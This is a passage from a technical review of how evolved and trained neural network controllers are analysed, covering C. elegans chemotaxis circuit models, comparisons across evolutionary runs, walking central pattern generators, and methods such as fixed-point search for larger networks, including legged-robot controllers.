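ASEL's all-or-none response also casts doubt on a 2015 finding that the worm's neck carries more information about rises than falls. That analysis assumed that ASEL's response grows with the size of the rise. If a single response shows only that a rise occurred, not how large it was, the difference could shrink or reverse.

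Chen and colleagues then let the connection strengths drift slowly at random, and the simulated worms wandered much as real ones do. The spread of their turning rates was 31.9° per millimetre, compared with 32.3° in real worms. The match is weak evidence for the proposed cause, because the researchers had evolved the amount of drift to reproduce that spread. The more useful result is that the simulated worms could still steer despite the drift, with their average score in the same kind of gradient falling only from 0.753 to 0.712.

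### Tests in living worms

The central prediction held in a direct test. Matsumoto, Toyoshima and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal sensorimotor integration guiding salt concentration navigation in Caenorhabditis elegans*, built a device that let worms move their heads freely while the salt concentration changed. A fall in salt during a ventral bend activated SMBD, the dorsal member of the SMB class of neck motor neurons, and this activation counteracted the bend. In the 2022 model, a fall in salt during a ventral head sweep likewise increases SMBD's output and steers the worm dorsally.

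The experiment confirms that the response depends on the phase of the head swing, but not that SMBD's position on its S-curve causes this dependence. Another neuron might combine the salt signal with the head's position before the signal reaches SMBD. *A Gate-and-Switch Model for Head Orientation Behaviors in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2018) describes a single interneuron that combines posture, sensation and movement. Recordings from AIZ could help decide between these explanations. If AIZ responds to salt the same way throughout the head swing, and SMBD does not, the combination happens after AIZ.

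The models did less well on the interneurons. Later experiments showed that AIY inhibits AIZ, and that AIZ becomes active together with ASER when salt falls. In the best 2013 circuit, AIY instead excites AIZ, and a fall in salt reduces AIZ's output. AIZL's response is also reversed in the 2022 networks.

Hironaka and Sumi (2025), in *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis*, evolved the ten-neuron circuit again with the AIY–AIZ connection fixed as inhibitory. Their best circuit scored 0.877 and reproduced the recorded activity of AIZ. The best circuit evolved without this restriction scored 0.855, but its AIZ responded the wrong way. A high behavioural score is therefore poor evidence that a circuit's interneurons work as the worm's do.

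| Prediction | Evidence from worms |
|---|---|
| The effect of salt on SMB depends on the phase of the head swing | Confirmed in 2024 |
| AIZ's output decreases when salt falls (Izquierdo and Beer's best circuit; AIZL in Chen and colleagues) | Contradicted by recordings |
| Corrections are larger when the worm is heading away from the peak | Apparently untested |
| Killing either AIZ cell impairs steering (Izquierdo and Beer), or only AIZL matters (Chen and colleagues) | Apparently untested |
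| Blocking the AIZ gap junction does more harm than blocking the AIY one | Apparently untested |

The prediction about larger corrections has become more credible because the 2013, 2022 and 2025 models all make it, but these models share many assumptions, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The prediction is the easiest to test, because testing it requires only detailed tracks of worms in a gradient.

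Together with the earlier argument about signs, the new measurements leave only one of the eight combinations, the one in Hironaka and Sumi's circuit. AIY inhibits AIZ, and AIZ becomes active with ASER, so ASER must inhibit AIY. A fall in salt also activates SMBD, so AIZ must excite SMBD. The argument assumes that the signal travels only along this path. A direct measurement of the connection from AIZ to SMB would test it, but Hironaka and Sumi report that the available data are insufficient.

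### What the connectome leaves open

The same wiring can produce opposite behaviours. Well-fed worms head for higher salt concentrations if they were raised in saltier surroundings than their current ones, and for lower concentrations if they were raised in less salty surroundings. Hironaka and Sumi reproduced this reversal by changing only the ASER–AIY connection from inhibitory to excitatory.

They propose that the worm makes this change by adjusting how much glutamate, a chemical messenger, ASER releases at rest. AIY has two kinds of glutamate receptor, one inhibitory and one excitatory. The excitatory kind may be about 200 times more sensitive, judging by a related receptor. At a high resting level, the excitatory kind would be saturated, so only the inhibitory kind would respond to further changes. At a low level, only the excitatory kind would respond. Researchers have found a similar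 mechanism for the worm's sharp turns, but nobody has yet measured the proposed change of sign at this connection.

The reversal in the model is also incomplete. With the sign changed, rises and falls in salt both turn the worm towards the side where its head is pointing, so the signals from ASEL and ASER oppose each other. Most simulated worms turned away from the peak, but some curved slightly towards it and passed it. If real worms reverse more completely, something else in the circuit must change as well.

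The signs of most of the worm's other connections are also uncertain. Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026) note in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* that direct electrical evidence is still lacking. Modellers commonly treat the connections from 26 neurons that release the messenger GABA as inhibitory and all others as excitatory. This rule gives the wrong sign for the connection from AIY to AIZ, where the messenger acetylcholine inhibits AIZ through a chloride channel. A large model that follows the rule may have the correct wiring but some wrong signs.

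The connectome also doesn't show which neurons a behaviour needs. *Neural sequences underlying directed turning in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2026) reports that SMB activity oscillates with head bending, which supports the rhythmic input in the models. Activity in three other neuron classes, SMD, SAA and RMD, also oscillates with head bending, but none of them is in the ten-neuron circuit. They may help produce the rhythm that the models are given as input, or they may also take part in steering.

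Adding a body is one way to replace the imposed rhythm. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network-Based Autonomous Search Model with Undulatory Locomotion Inspired by Caenorhabditis Elegans*, evolved a three-neuron rhythm generator with 15 parameters and connected it to a body of 12 jointed rods. Feedback from each joint passed the bend along the body. They built in the phase-dependent steering by hand, so the model shows that the mechanism can steer an undulating body but doesn't show that evolution would find it in such a body. Evolving the rhythm and the steering together would be a harder test, because the salt signal could then disturb the rhythm it depends on.

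## Comparing the solutions of independent evolutionary runs

The 27 worm circuits that Izquierdo and Beer analysed shared a steering mechanism, but their interneurons responded to salt in different ways. Analysing only one circuit would not have shown which features belonged to the mechanism and which were specific to one evolutionary run. Biologists have the same difficulty with animals. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* suggests that some circuit diagrams drawn 60 or 70 years ago rest on one or two observations of a connection that researchers assumed was present in every animal of the species.

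### How many runs to compare

Networks from the same final population usually share recent ancestors, so a hundred of them may be near copies of one solution. Each additional independent solution therefore requires another evolutionary run. If a fraction p of good solutions use a particular mechanism, the chance that n successful runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a mechanism used by one good solution in five, that chance is 80% for one run, 21% for seven runs and about 0.2% for 27 runs.

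A feature shared by a few solutions may not be shared by all good ones. If ten randomly sampled good solutions all have the feature, up to 26% of good solutions could still lack it, at the 95% confidence level.

### Matching neurons by role

The numbering of interneurons is arbitrary. Swapping two interneurons, along with all their connections and other parameters, changes the list of weights but not the network's behavior. A network with ten interneurons can therefore be written as about 3.6 million different lists. Sensory and motor neurons keep their labels because each has a fixed link to the body.

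The numbering of interneurons can be misleading when the two analysed agents for Beer's circle-and-diamond task are compared. For objects starting on the right, Fitzpatrick could reverse his agent's choice by briefly disturbing either the second or the fifth of its five interneurons. In Beer's agent, the connection that stops the agent beneath a circle from the right runs from the fifth interneuron to the second. But these networks are symmetrical, with two mirror-image pairs of interneurons and one neuron in the middle, so exchanging the two pairs, or the two members of one pair, changes only the numbers. Apart from the numbering, the agents agree only in that each relies on one neuron from each pair, and four of the ten possible choices of two interneurons have that property.

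To match neurons properly, the analyst has to compare what they do: which inputs excite them, which way they drive the body, and when disturbing them changes the outcome.

### Why an average network may fail

Averaging the parameters of several good networks and analysing the result can be misleading. A variant of the earlier two-neuron oscillator, with all time constants equal to 1, illustrates the problem.

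| | Network A | Network B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-weight of each neuron | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Weight from neuron 2 to neuron 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Weight from neuron 1 to neuron 2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Bias of neuron 1 | −2.75 | −1.75 | −2.25 |
| Bias of neuron 2 | −1.75 | −2.75 | −2.25 |
| Long-run behaviour | Oscillates | Oscillates | Each neuron stays on or off |

Network B is network A with its two neurons exchanged. If both are interneurons, matching them by role makes the two networks identical. If neuron 1 drives a foot, however, its label is fixed, and the networks differ because neuron 2 excites the foot neuron in A and inhibits it in B. They can still produce the same foot rhythm, since neuron 2's output in B is 1 minus its output in A at each moment, and the opposite sign of its connection to the foot neuron cancels this difference.

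In the average network, the neurons have no effect on each other. Each has a net input of −2.25, at the centre of its bistable band, and settles at an output of about 0.22 or 0.78, so the foot stops moving.

The averages are also misleading about which connections matter. Both cross-weights average zero, although cutting either connection would stop the rhythm in both A and B. The product of the cross-weights is −1 in both networks. In each, one neuron excites the other and is inhibited by it in return, and this loop produces the rhythm.

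Averaging the parameters of two good solutions sometimes gives another good solution. In the earlier example of a stage in a walking cycle, two combinations of time constant and threshold both gave a duration of 1.39. Their average gives 1.43, an error of 3%. Averaging is safe if every straight line between two good sets of parameters passes only through other good sets. It can fail if the good sets form a curved region or several separate ones.

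The same caution applies to measurements from animals. *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit*, a study of heart motor neurons, notes that averaging disparate measurements can cause errors when the values come from a concave region. The researchers recorded connection strengths and activity from the same animals, but a model with the measured strengths did not reproduce the activity. The model may have failed because they averaged responses of two distinct sizes, but simple measurement error could also explain it, since the circuit depends on the relative strengths of its inputs and one wrong value can unbalance it.

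### Walking circuits with three, four and five neurons

Beer, Chiel and Gallagher compared populations of central pattern generators for walking in the second part of *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking*. They evolved circuits with three, four and five neurons, which had 15, 24 and 35 parameters respectively. A leg needs three motor neurons, so the four-neuron circuits had one interneuron and the five-neuron circuits had two. The researchers then divided the ten best circuits of each size into dynamical modules, which are groups of neurons that change together while the rest stay nearly constant.

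Both the connections and the other parameters varied significantly between circuits. Even so, the researchers identified six principles:

| Principle | How general it was |
|---|---|
| Circuits with more interneurons walk better | A trend across the three populations |
| A circuit divides into dynamical modules | The ten best circuits of each size |
| Each module has several stable patterns of output | The modules of these circuits |
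| Modules destabilise one another in a closed chain | The general explanation of the rhythm |
| A module can consist of a single neuron | Frequent |
| The grouping into modules changes during the cycle | Frequent |

The closed chain is central to the explanation. Each module would stay in one of its stable patterns if its inputs were fixed, but when one module changes pattern it destabilises the next, and this continues around the chain until the first module changes again. Single-neuron modules sometimes had an identifiable function; for example, a slow neuron might set how long the foot stays down.

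Beer and colleagues also enumerated the possible modular structures. A simplified count shows how quickly the number can grow. Suppose every neuron switches once as the leg goes from stance to swing, alone or together with others. Three neurons can then switch in 13 different sequences, four in 75 and five in 541. The return to stance can follow a different sequence, which gives 169, 5,625 and 292,681 combinations for the whole cycle. Ten circuits can show that circuits with different sequences all rely on a closed chain, but they are far too few to determine which of the five-neuron sequences evolution favours.

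The researchers explained the coexistence of shared principles and variable parameters by degeneracy, meaning that different structures can have the same effect. Degeneracy occurs at each of three steps:

- From parameters to neural dynamics: networks A and B have different weights, but neuron 1 has the same rhythm in both.
- From neural dynamics to behaviour: the foot can only be up or down, so a foot neuron with an output of 0.8 may have the same effect as one with an output of 0.99.
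- From behaviour to fitness: the score counts only distance, so different ways of stepping can earn the same score.

The distance a one-legged body covers in a stance grows with the square of the stance's duration T, so its average speed with a return swing of duration R is proportional to T²/(T + R). A stance of 4 with a return of 4 gives 2, and so does a stance of 3 with a return of 1.5. An analyst who compared only the neural recordings would see two quite different rhythms and might not realise that they move the body equally fast. Beer and colleagues therefore found it essential to analyse the body in order to relate neural activity to behaviour.

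These principles may not apply to mediocre circuits, because the researchers chose the best ones. The task also favours neurons that switch between extremes, because a foot is either up or down and a strong push moves the body further. Most motor neurons in the worm circuits respond smoothly, so dividing those circuits into stages in which neurons stay nearly constant may be less useful. A dynamical module also doesn't have to perform a separate function. Beer and colleagues saw no compelling reason, without other constraints, to expect circuits with more interneurons to divide into functional parts.

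### Which connections a walker needs

The circuits compared so far could use every possible connection. In "Connection and Coordination", Psujek, Ames and Beer (2006) examined how a walking circuit's architecture, the set of connections it can use, affects its evolution. According to a reader's notes on the paper (enfascination, *Connection and Coordination*), the study covered all architectures of up to four neurons and a representative sample of those with five.

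Simple counting suggests why they sampled the five-neuron case. If every neuron may keep its self-connection and the labels of all neurons are fixed, the connections between different neurons can be present or absent in the following numbers of ways:

| Neurons | Possible architectures | Architectures with no loop between neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 25 (39%) |
| 4 | 4,096 | 543 (13%) |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 29,281 (3%) |

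A network in the last column cannot sustain a rhythm without a sensor, whatever its weights. At least one of its neurons receives no input from the others, so that neuron settles to an equilibrium. Any neuron that depends only on it then receives a nearly constant input and settles too, and so on through the network. Such a network might still produce a single step before it settles.

Psujek and colleagues worked out which architectural conditions are necessary and sufficient for a walking controller to reach each of three fitness plateaus: single steps, coordinated steps and well-coordinated steps. They also found that architectures differ in evolvability, which is how readily evolution improves them. An architecture that permits good walking may therefore rarely produce it, and a set of successful runs will contain more of the architectures that evolution can easily improve.

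The architecture still allows many different dynamics, as enfascination points out. Networks A and B have the same connections but with opposite signs, so a diagram showing only which neurons connect would be identical for both.

### Two agents for circles and diamonds

Fitzpatrick's agent approached the object once and committed early, whereas Beer's scanned back and forth and committed firmly only near the end of the fall. A reader could easily take these differences as evidence that evolution finds different mechanisms for the same task.

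However, the agents also had different eyes, with Fitzpatrick's seven rays spread over twice the angle of Beer's. If the rays are evenly spaced, then at a distance of 100 units, neighbouring rays near the centre are about 17.6 units apart in Fitzpatrick's agent and 8.7 in Beer's. A circle 30 units wide would touch one or two rays of the wider eye but three or four of the narrower one. With so few rays on the object, measuring width by the gap between two sensor signals may be easier than scanning. The searches also differed. Fitzpatrick needed several thousand generations to obtain a fully competent agent, while Beer's best agent emerged after 80. The contrast between the agents therefore does not show how much two runs with the same body and procedure would differ.

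Beer could have made a better comparison using his seven high-scoring runs, although the protocol varied slightly between them, but he analysed only the best agent. In 2003 he wrote that a study of many such agents was still to be done, but none appears to have followed for the original task.

The closest substitute seems to be *Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks* (2017), which analyses an ensemble of runs whose agents catch circles and avoid lines. Their neurons communicate by brief pulses instead of continuous outputs. The researchers inferred an "effective network" of influences during behaviour using transfer entropy, which measures how much one neuron's past helps to predict another's future beyond what the second neuron's own past shows. They found clusters of effective networks specific to catching or avoiding. Neither this study nor the falling-block experiments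 of Marstaller and colleagues establishes how common Beer's scanning strategy is.

A population study of the original task could begin by presenting objects of width 30 to 100 to every successful agent and recording which ones it catches. This test doesn't require analyzing the network. Agents that scan as Beer's does should show several peaks in catching, and an analyst could then look in those agents for his no-motion region and the circuit that stops the agent.

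### The level at which solutions agree

The fifth test of understanding is whether an account of one controller holds for other solutions. An account can fail this test at the level of weights and still pass it at the level of dynamics. The food-learning circuits, for example, contained different finite state machines that all reduced to the same minimal one. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports a similar pattern in trained networks, tracing a variety of behaviour to a handful of dynamical mechanisms. Solutions varied substantially on three tasks but much less on a fourth, in which the context determined which input the network should add up over time. How much solutions agree therefore depends on the task, so finding a common mechanism for walking would not show that another task has one.

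Some features of a single solution may be general while others are not, and telling them apart requires repeated runs. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that in networks trained to switch between rhythms, the neurons behind one rhythm stayed relatively independent in most training runs, but the relations between the other three rhythms varied.

However, comparing weights and activity may not be enough to classify solutions. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) discusses a framework by Huang and colleagues that compares independently trained networks by their weights, their activity and the spread of their errors on unfamiliar inputs. Weights and activity show how widely the solutions are scattered. The errors show whether solutions that perform equally well in training also do so in conditions they were not optimised for.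 For movement, the paper suggests adding a load, changing the body's inertia or removing a sensory signal. For example, a reflexive walker and a central pattern generator may cover the same distance with their original leg but would perform differently with a longer one.

Shared principles can answer the objection that every solution is different if they are specific enough to be tested. "The network produces a rhythm" is too general, because it is true of every central pattern generator and doesn't explain how any of them works. The closed-chain principle predicts that clamping a neuron whose switching triggers the next module should stop the rhythm, while clamping a neuron that only follows the chain should not. This prediction applies to circuits with quite different weights, but the analyst still has to examine each circuit to find out which neurons belong to the chain.

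## Extending the analysis to larger networks

The walking circuits that Beer, Chiel and Gallagher compared had at most five neurons, and Beer's circle-and-diamond agent had 14. A controller trained for a legged robot can have hundreds of variables. Some steps of the analysis become impossible at that size, but others hardly change.

### What grows with the number of neurons

For a fully connected CTRNN, three quantities grow quickly:

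| Neurons, N | Parameters, N² + 2N | Ways to choose three neurons to plot | Equilibria if all neurons are bistable and unconnected, 3^N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 10 | 243 |
| 14 | 224 | 364 | 4,782,969 |
| 100 | 10,200 | 161,700 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ |

A phase portrait, a drawing of trajectories in state space, can show only two or three variables, so for a network of a hundred neurons it leaves out at least 97. Having more parameters makes it harder to map which networks behave in which way, and having more equilibria makes frozen-input analysis harder, because that analysis ideally finds all of them at each input.

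The last column makes the problem look harder than it is, though. Unconnected neurons can be analyzed one at a time, so a hundred short calculations would describe all 5 × 10⁴⁷ equilibria. Connections make the analysis hard because whether one neuron can stay on then depends on which others are on. They can also remove most of the equilibria, so a large network may have only a few.

Simulating a hundred neurons takes about 400 times as many multiplications per time step as simulating five, which is still very little for a computer. Once the analyst has found an equilibrium, calculating its hundred eigenvalues takes a fraction of a second. Cutting a connection is as easy as in a small network, although choosing among 10,000 connections is harder. The main drawback is that the analyst can no longer be sure of having found every equilibrium and rhythm.

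### Bifurcation surfaces beyond three neurons

Haschke and Steil (2004), in *Input Space Bifurcation Manifolds of RNNs*, reached this limit at three neurons. Their networks update in discrete steps and use the hyperbolic tangent as the activation function. They held the weights fixed and looked for the external inputs at which an equilibrium bifurcates. Discrete-time networks have three basic kinds of bifurcation: the fold, period doubling, in which a steady network begins to alternate between two states, and the discrete-time counterpart of the Hopf bifurcation.

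The analysis first solves for the slopes of the S-curves and then converts them into inputs, as Beer did for CTRNNs. This conversion makes larger networks difficult to analyze because it turns one surface into as many as 2^N, where N is the number of neurons. A three-neuron network can have up to eight surfaces, and a fourteen-neuron network up to 16,384.

The number of points to calculate grows even faster. Suppose the analyst tries a hundred values of each slope. With three neurons, two slopes determine the third, giving 10,000 combinations and up to 80,000 points in input space. With five neurons, there are up to 3.2 billion points, on surfaces in a five-dimensional space. Haschke and Steil judged both calculating and plotting the surfaces infeasible for more than three neurons. Leaving the results in terms of slopes would not help, because networks with the same slopes can have one stable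 equilibrium or several equilibria.

When a robot has many neurons but only two or three sensors, the analyst needs only a slice through the input space. Haschke and Steil argue that this slice is still complicated, because the bifurcation conditions involve every neuron. However, the analyst often doesn't need the whole slice. Numerical methods can follow one equilibrium as a single input changes and detect where it disappears or loses stability. This is practical in networks of far more than three neurons, but it finds only the equilibria connected to the starting one.

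An example from Haschke and Steil suggests that the difficulty of the analysis depends more on a network's recurrent parts than on its number of neurons. They built a cascade in which two neurons oscillate and drive a third, which has a self-connection strong enough to make it bistable but sends nothing back. They derived the cascade's qualitative behaviour without calculating any bifurcation surfaces. The pair alone sets the frequency, while the third neuron's input changes the size of that neuron's oscillation. If the pair drives it strongly enough, the third neuron flips between its two stable branches and produces a nearly rectangular wave. They report that the bifurcation conditions for any cascade separate into conditions for its recurrent parts.

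Beer's circle-and-diamond agent also has this form. Its network has 14 neurons, but the only loops within it are among the five interneurons, so the recurrent part is no larger than the controller of one insect-like leg. A hundred neurons arranged as a cascade of small loops may be easier to analyse than ten neurons that all affect one another, although the analyst still has to work out how each part responds to the changing output of the part before it.

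### Inputs, time scales and tasks

More varied inputs can also make a network harder to analyse, even if it has no more neurons. Frozen-input analysis repeats the search for equilibria at each combination of inputs, so trying ten values for each of seven independent sensors would take ten million searches. Beer avoided this because his agent's seven rays all responded to one object, whose position he could describe with two numbers. Several moving objects of different shapes would have taken more numbers to describe, and therefore many more searches, even with the same seven sensors.

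The usual reductions need a gap between the time scales of the fast and slow variables. Even in the earlier pair, with time constants of 1 and 100, treating the fast neuron as settled gave a period that was too short. If a hundred neurons have time constants spread evenly from 1 to 100, there is no natural place to divide them into fast and slow groups. The analyst can instead look for combinations of neurons that change slowly, but has to find them from the network's dynamics rather than its list of parameters.

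A harder task doesn't necessarily need a larger network. An agent with two interneurons caught both falling circles in 97% of trials, and three neurons were enough to learn which food was edible. An evolved or trained network may also have a hundred neurons for a task that three could perform. A harder task does require more behavioural analysis, because the analyst must find which situations differ in what the agent must do and test the agent in each.

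### Will it scale up?

Beer's 2003 paper immediately prompted the question of whether this kind of analysis could extend to larger networks. The commentaries dblp lists in the same issue include Shimon Edelman's "But Will It Scale Up? Not without Representations" and Thomas Koehnle and Jeffrey Schank's "Power Tools Needed for the Dynamical Toolbox". Their titles suggest two different obstacles: the concepts researchers use to explain a larger agent and the methods they have for analysing it. Nepomnyashchikh and Podgornyj, who had their own article in the issue, also wrote a reply to comments, titled "Are There Tools to Build a Complex Dynamical Agent?", but that title concerns building agents.

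In the paper itself, Beer was willing to call internal states representations if researchers could reliably identify them and if they had a meaning of their own and usefully stood for the agent's goals or surroundings. He found none in his agent, not even a combination of interneuron activity that stood for the object's width. He also warned against stretching the word to cover any internal state that correlates with the world, because the claim that minds work by manipulating representations would then mean very little.

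This standard leaves open whether larger agents have representations, which would make analysis easier. If everything a hundred-neuron controller does about walls depended on one internal estimate of distance, an analyst could replace many neural states with a single variable. The analyst would have to test this variable by setting the estimate to a false value, which should make the robot act as if the wall were at that distance. Beer conceded that his task was a weak test, since the object never leaves the agent's view. The later agent that compares two falling objects would be a better test.

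Clark raised a different problem about scaling. He saw that dynamical explanation is appealing because it treats neural, bodily and environmental variables alike, but he doubted that this would suit an agent like the child in his video-game example, whose judgement can differ from her movement. Some influences affect what such an agent judges or remembers, while others, such as habit, affect its movement directly. A plot that mixes the two kinds of influence could hide the most important distinction.

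Clark accepted that the body can contribute to cognitive work, as in counting on one's fingers, but he objected to losing track of what each variable contributes. This is a fair warning about the first stage of Beer's analysis but a weaker objection to the later stages, which separated those contributions. In principle, an analyst could also work out which variables in a larger agent affect a judgement and which affect only the movement. In practice, the analyst would first have to find a few useful variables among hundreds.

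Beer had only predicted that the field would need new methods. One that researchers now use on large networks came from work on trained networks, not evolved ones.

### Searching for points where the network slows down

David Sussillo and Omri Barak described this method in *Opening the Black Box* (2013). Instead of solving for equilibria, which is hard in many dimensions, the analyst looks for states where the network moves slowly. For a CTRNN with constant input, one can measure the speed at each state by

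$$q(y) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{dy_i}{dt}\right)^2$$

The quantity q is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. The analyst starts from many states and repeatedly adjusts each one to reduce q. Searches that end at the same state count as one point. The analyst then calculates the Jacobian at each point and uses its eigenvalues to describe how the network behaves nearby.

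Running the network forwards until it settles leads only to attractors, whereas this search can also find saddles and unstable equilibria. Saddles are useful because they often lie on the boundary between the states that lead to one attractor and those that lead to another. The eigenvalues can also show that a large network behaves simply near a particular point. For example, if time constants are 1, one eigenvalue is −0.01 and the other 99 are near −1, disturbances fade within a few time units in every direction except one, where they last for about a hundred. During that time, one variable describes most of the network's memory.

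The search also finds places where the network slows down without stopping. For example, the earlier neuron with a self-weight of 8 and a net input of −2.9 is just past its fold. At its slowest point, its state changes at about 0.034 per time constant, so q is about 0.0006. An analyst who kept only exact equilibria would report the high state and miss the reason for the long delay.

A more serious gap is that the search can miss rhythms. A network running through a cycle never stops and need not become especially slow, so the search may find only the equilibrium inside the cycle. A related method can find cycles, but it requires some idea of the rhythm beforehand, usually from a simulation. The analyst chooses one moment in the cycle, runs the network until that moment recurs, and searches for a state that returns to itself.

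Like simulation, the search may miss equilibria. In a network of fourteen unconnected bistable neurons, for example, 10,000 searches could find at most about 0.2% of the equilibria. Each set of results also applies to one constant input, so the analyst still has to choose inputs that resemble those the robot receives.

### Networks with fewer effective variables

Some large networks reduce exactly to small ones. The simplest case is a network of rank one, in which the weight from neuron j to neuron i is a product a_i·b_j. Each neuron has one number for how strongly it receives and another for how strongly it sends. If all the time constants are equal and the inputs are constant, the states soon approach y_i = a_i·κ + I_i, where the single variable κ obeys

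$$\tau\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + \sum_{j=1}^{N} b_j\,\sigma(a_j\kappa + \theta_j + I_j)$$

Any difference from this pattern shrinks to 37% of its initial size in one time constant. The number of variables therefore falls from N to one, however large N is. A rank-two network, whose weights are sums of two such products, has two variables, so an analyst can again draw nullclines and use the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem. Each input that varies independently adds another variable.

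For example, let each of a hundred neurons have a bias of −4 and receive a connection of weight 0.08 from every neuron, including itself. The equation for κ is then the same as for the one-neuron memory with a self-weight of 8. The network has three equilibria instead of 5 × 10⁴⁷, and it stores one bit. Removing n neurons lowers the effective self-weight to 0.08(100 − n), so the fold formula predicts that the memory persists after any 15 neurons are removed but fails when a sixteenth is removed. Removing one neuron at a time, and restoring it before removing the next, would therefore suggest that no neuron matters.

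Evolution is unlikely to produce an exactly low-rank weight matrix unless the experimenter imposes one. One can approximate a matrix by its strongest few components, but this may remove the behaviour being explained. For example, the weight matrix of the two-neuron oscillator has two components of equal strength, and dropping either leaves a network with a single effective variable, which cannot oscillate. The analyst should therefore test the approximate network in the robot's body, as with a pruned network.

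Replacing each S-curve with straight lines also makes a network easier to analyse. Suppose a neuron's output is 0 below x = −2, rises linearly to 1 at x = 2 and stays there. The corners at x = −2 and x = 2 divide the network's state space into regions, and the network is linear within each one. Solving one set of linear equations gives the only possible equilibrium in a region, and the analyst then checks that the solution lies in that region. Repeating this for every region finds every equilibrium, except in the rare cases where the equations have no unique solution.

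With three pieces per neuron, there are 3^N regions. At 100,000 regions per second, a complete search takes about 48 seconds for 14 neurons, 10 hours for 20 and 65 years for 30. If each neuron has one corner, a search takes about three hours for 30 neurons but is still infeasible for a hundred. A designer can limit the number of regions by giving only some neurons a corner. A hundred-neuron network in which ten neurons have one corner each and the rest are linear has only 1,024 regions.

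Replacing the sigmoids in an existing network with piecewise-linear functions can give misleading results. With a self-weight of 8 and a net input of −4, the piecewise-linear neuron has its low equilibrium at x = −4, close to the sigmoid neuron's −3.83. But it is bistable for net inputs between −6 and −2, a range nearly twice as wide as the sigmoid neuron's range of −5.07 to −2.93. An analyst who used the piecewise-linear version to predict when a robot would switch movements could be badly wrong. It is safer to evolve or train the controller with piecewise-linear neurons from the start.

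### A controller made of saddles

Egbert, Jeong and Postlethwaite (2020), in *Where Computation and Dynamics Meet*, extended this approach by building a controller around a structure they already understood. They wanted to avoid the high-dimensional controllers that evolutionary and other algorithms often produce, whose dynamics can be almost impossible to analyse. Their controller must contain a heteroclinic network, which is a set of equilibria, typically saddles, joined by trajectories that lead from one to another. The system's state lingers near one saddle, leaves along an unstable direction and approaches the next. The network resembles a finite state machine with the saddles as its states, except that it changes continuously in continuous time.

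Some of the controller's behaviour on a minimal categorical perception task could be described as transitions between states. Other behaviour, which was essential to the task, depended on a subtle, continuing interaction with the environment that this description leaves out.

The time spent near a saddle shows how this can happen. If the state arrives at a small distance ε from the saddle, along a direction in which distances grow at rate λ, it takes about ln(1/ε)/λ to reach a distance of 1. With λ = 1, an arrival distance of 0.01 gives a delay of 4.6, and 0.0001 gives 9.2. Two visits to the same saddle can therefore differ considerably in length, and a slight sensory input during a visit can change when the state leaves and where it goes. The robot's body keeps moving during the delay, but a list of saddles doesn't show how long the delay lasts or where the state goes next.

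Of the five tests of understanding, an architecture like this mainly helps with description. The designer knows in advance where the important states are, but still has to predict how the robot will behave when its own movements change the input.

### Robust and fragile walking robots

Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, applied fixed-point search to controllers for a simulated four-legged robot called ANYmal. The controllers were trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to increase a reward. The robot earned more reward the more closely it followed commands for speed and direction, and lost reward for faults such as hitting its knees.

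Each controller receives 36 signals, including the robot's velocity, joint angles and commands. Two ordinary layers of 512 and 256 units process these signals and feed a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network whose cells have gates that control how much stored information they keep and release. The LSTM has 128 cells with two variables each, giving 256 recurrent variables. The controller's output sets the torques of the robot's 12 joint motors.

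Rush and colleagues compared two versions of a recurrent controller. The learning algorithm traced the effects of the recurrent states back over 16 time steps (320 milliseconds) in one version and four (80 milliseconds) in the other. During training, both versions were subjected to random pushes of up to 0.23 times the robot's weight along each axis. The researchers then pushed walking robots sideways for 100 or 200 milliseconds. The 16-step version reliably recovered from pushes of up to 3.5 times body weight in one direction and 3 in the other. The four-step version reliably recovered only up to 2.5 and 1.5 times body weight and did worse than a controller with no recurrence, so recurrence does not guarantee stability.

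The search for fixed points, the usual term for equilibria in this literature, gave these results:

| | Robust controller | Fragile controller |
|---|---|---|
| Attractors | 2 | 2 |
| Saddles | 1 | 4 |
| Marginally stable points | 0 | 1 |
| When told to stand | Stands still | Steps in place |

The robust controller's two attractors and the saddle between them lie in the middle of the loop that its activity follows during walking. The fragile controller's attractors lie farther from the middle. Rush and colleagues link the fragile controller's more complicated arrangement to its poorer balance.

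The connection is plausible but incomplete. If the fragile robot keeps stepping, either its network has a rhythm of its own at that input or the moving legs keep changing the input, and a fixed-point search detects neither. The equilibria also seem to be those of an LSTM with no input. That condition doesn't occur in the robot, because the earlier layers have biases and send the LSTM a signal even when every sensor reads zero. Rush and colleagues expect that without those biases both networks would settle and both robots would stand still. Holding the 36 signals at values recorded from a standing robot would show whether the stepping is a reflex or an internal rhythm.

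A steadily walking robot receives nearly the same sequence of inputs at every step, so an analyst would not need to cover all 10³⁶ combinations that ten values for each of 36 signals would give. The analyst could record the signals at 50 moments in one step and search for equilibria at each. This would show where the network's state is heading throughout the step, much as Beer's velocity field did for a falling object.

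Rush and colleagues also disturbed the recurrent state directly, pushing it along the leading principal components of its activity while the robot walked at 2 metres per second. A push along the current direction of neural activity shifted the timing of the gait, while a push at right angles to it had almost no effect. Activity returned to its normal pattern within half a gait cycle. They took this as evidence that the network's dynamics are structured and occupy few dimensions, as other researchers had found in monkeys reaching for targets.

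This is better evidence than a plot of activity because it comes from an intervention, but almost any stable rhythm would respond similarly. Suppose a state moves at a constant rate round a circle of radius 2 that attracts nearby states. A push of 0.5 along the circle permanently shifts the state about 14° ahead of where it would have been, while the displacement from an outward push of the same size dies away. The experiment therefore supports the existence of a stable cycle in the walking robot, but it doesn't show whether the cycle comes mainly from the network or from the loop through the legs.

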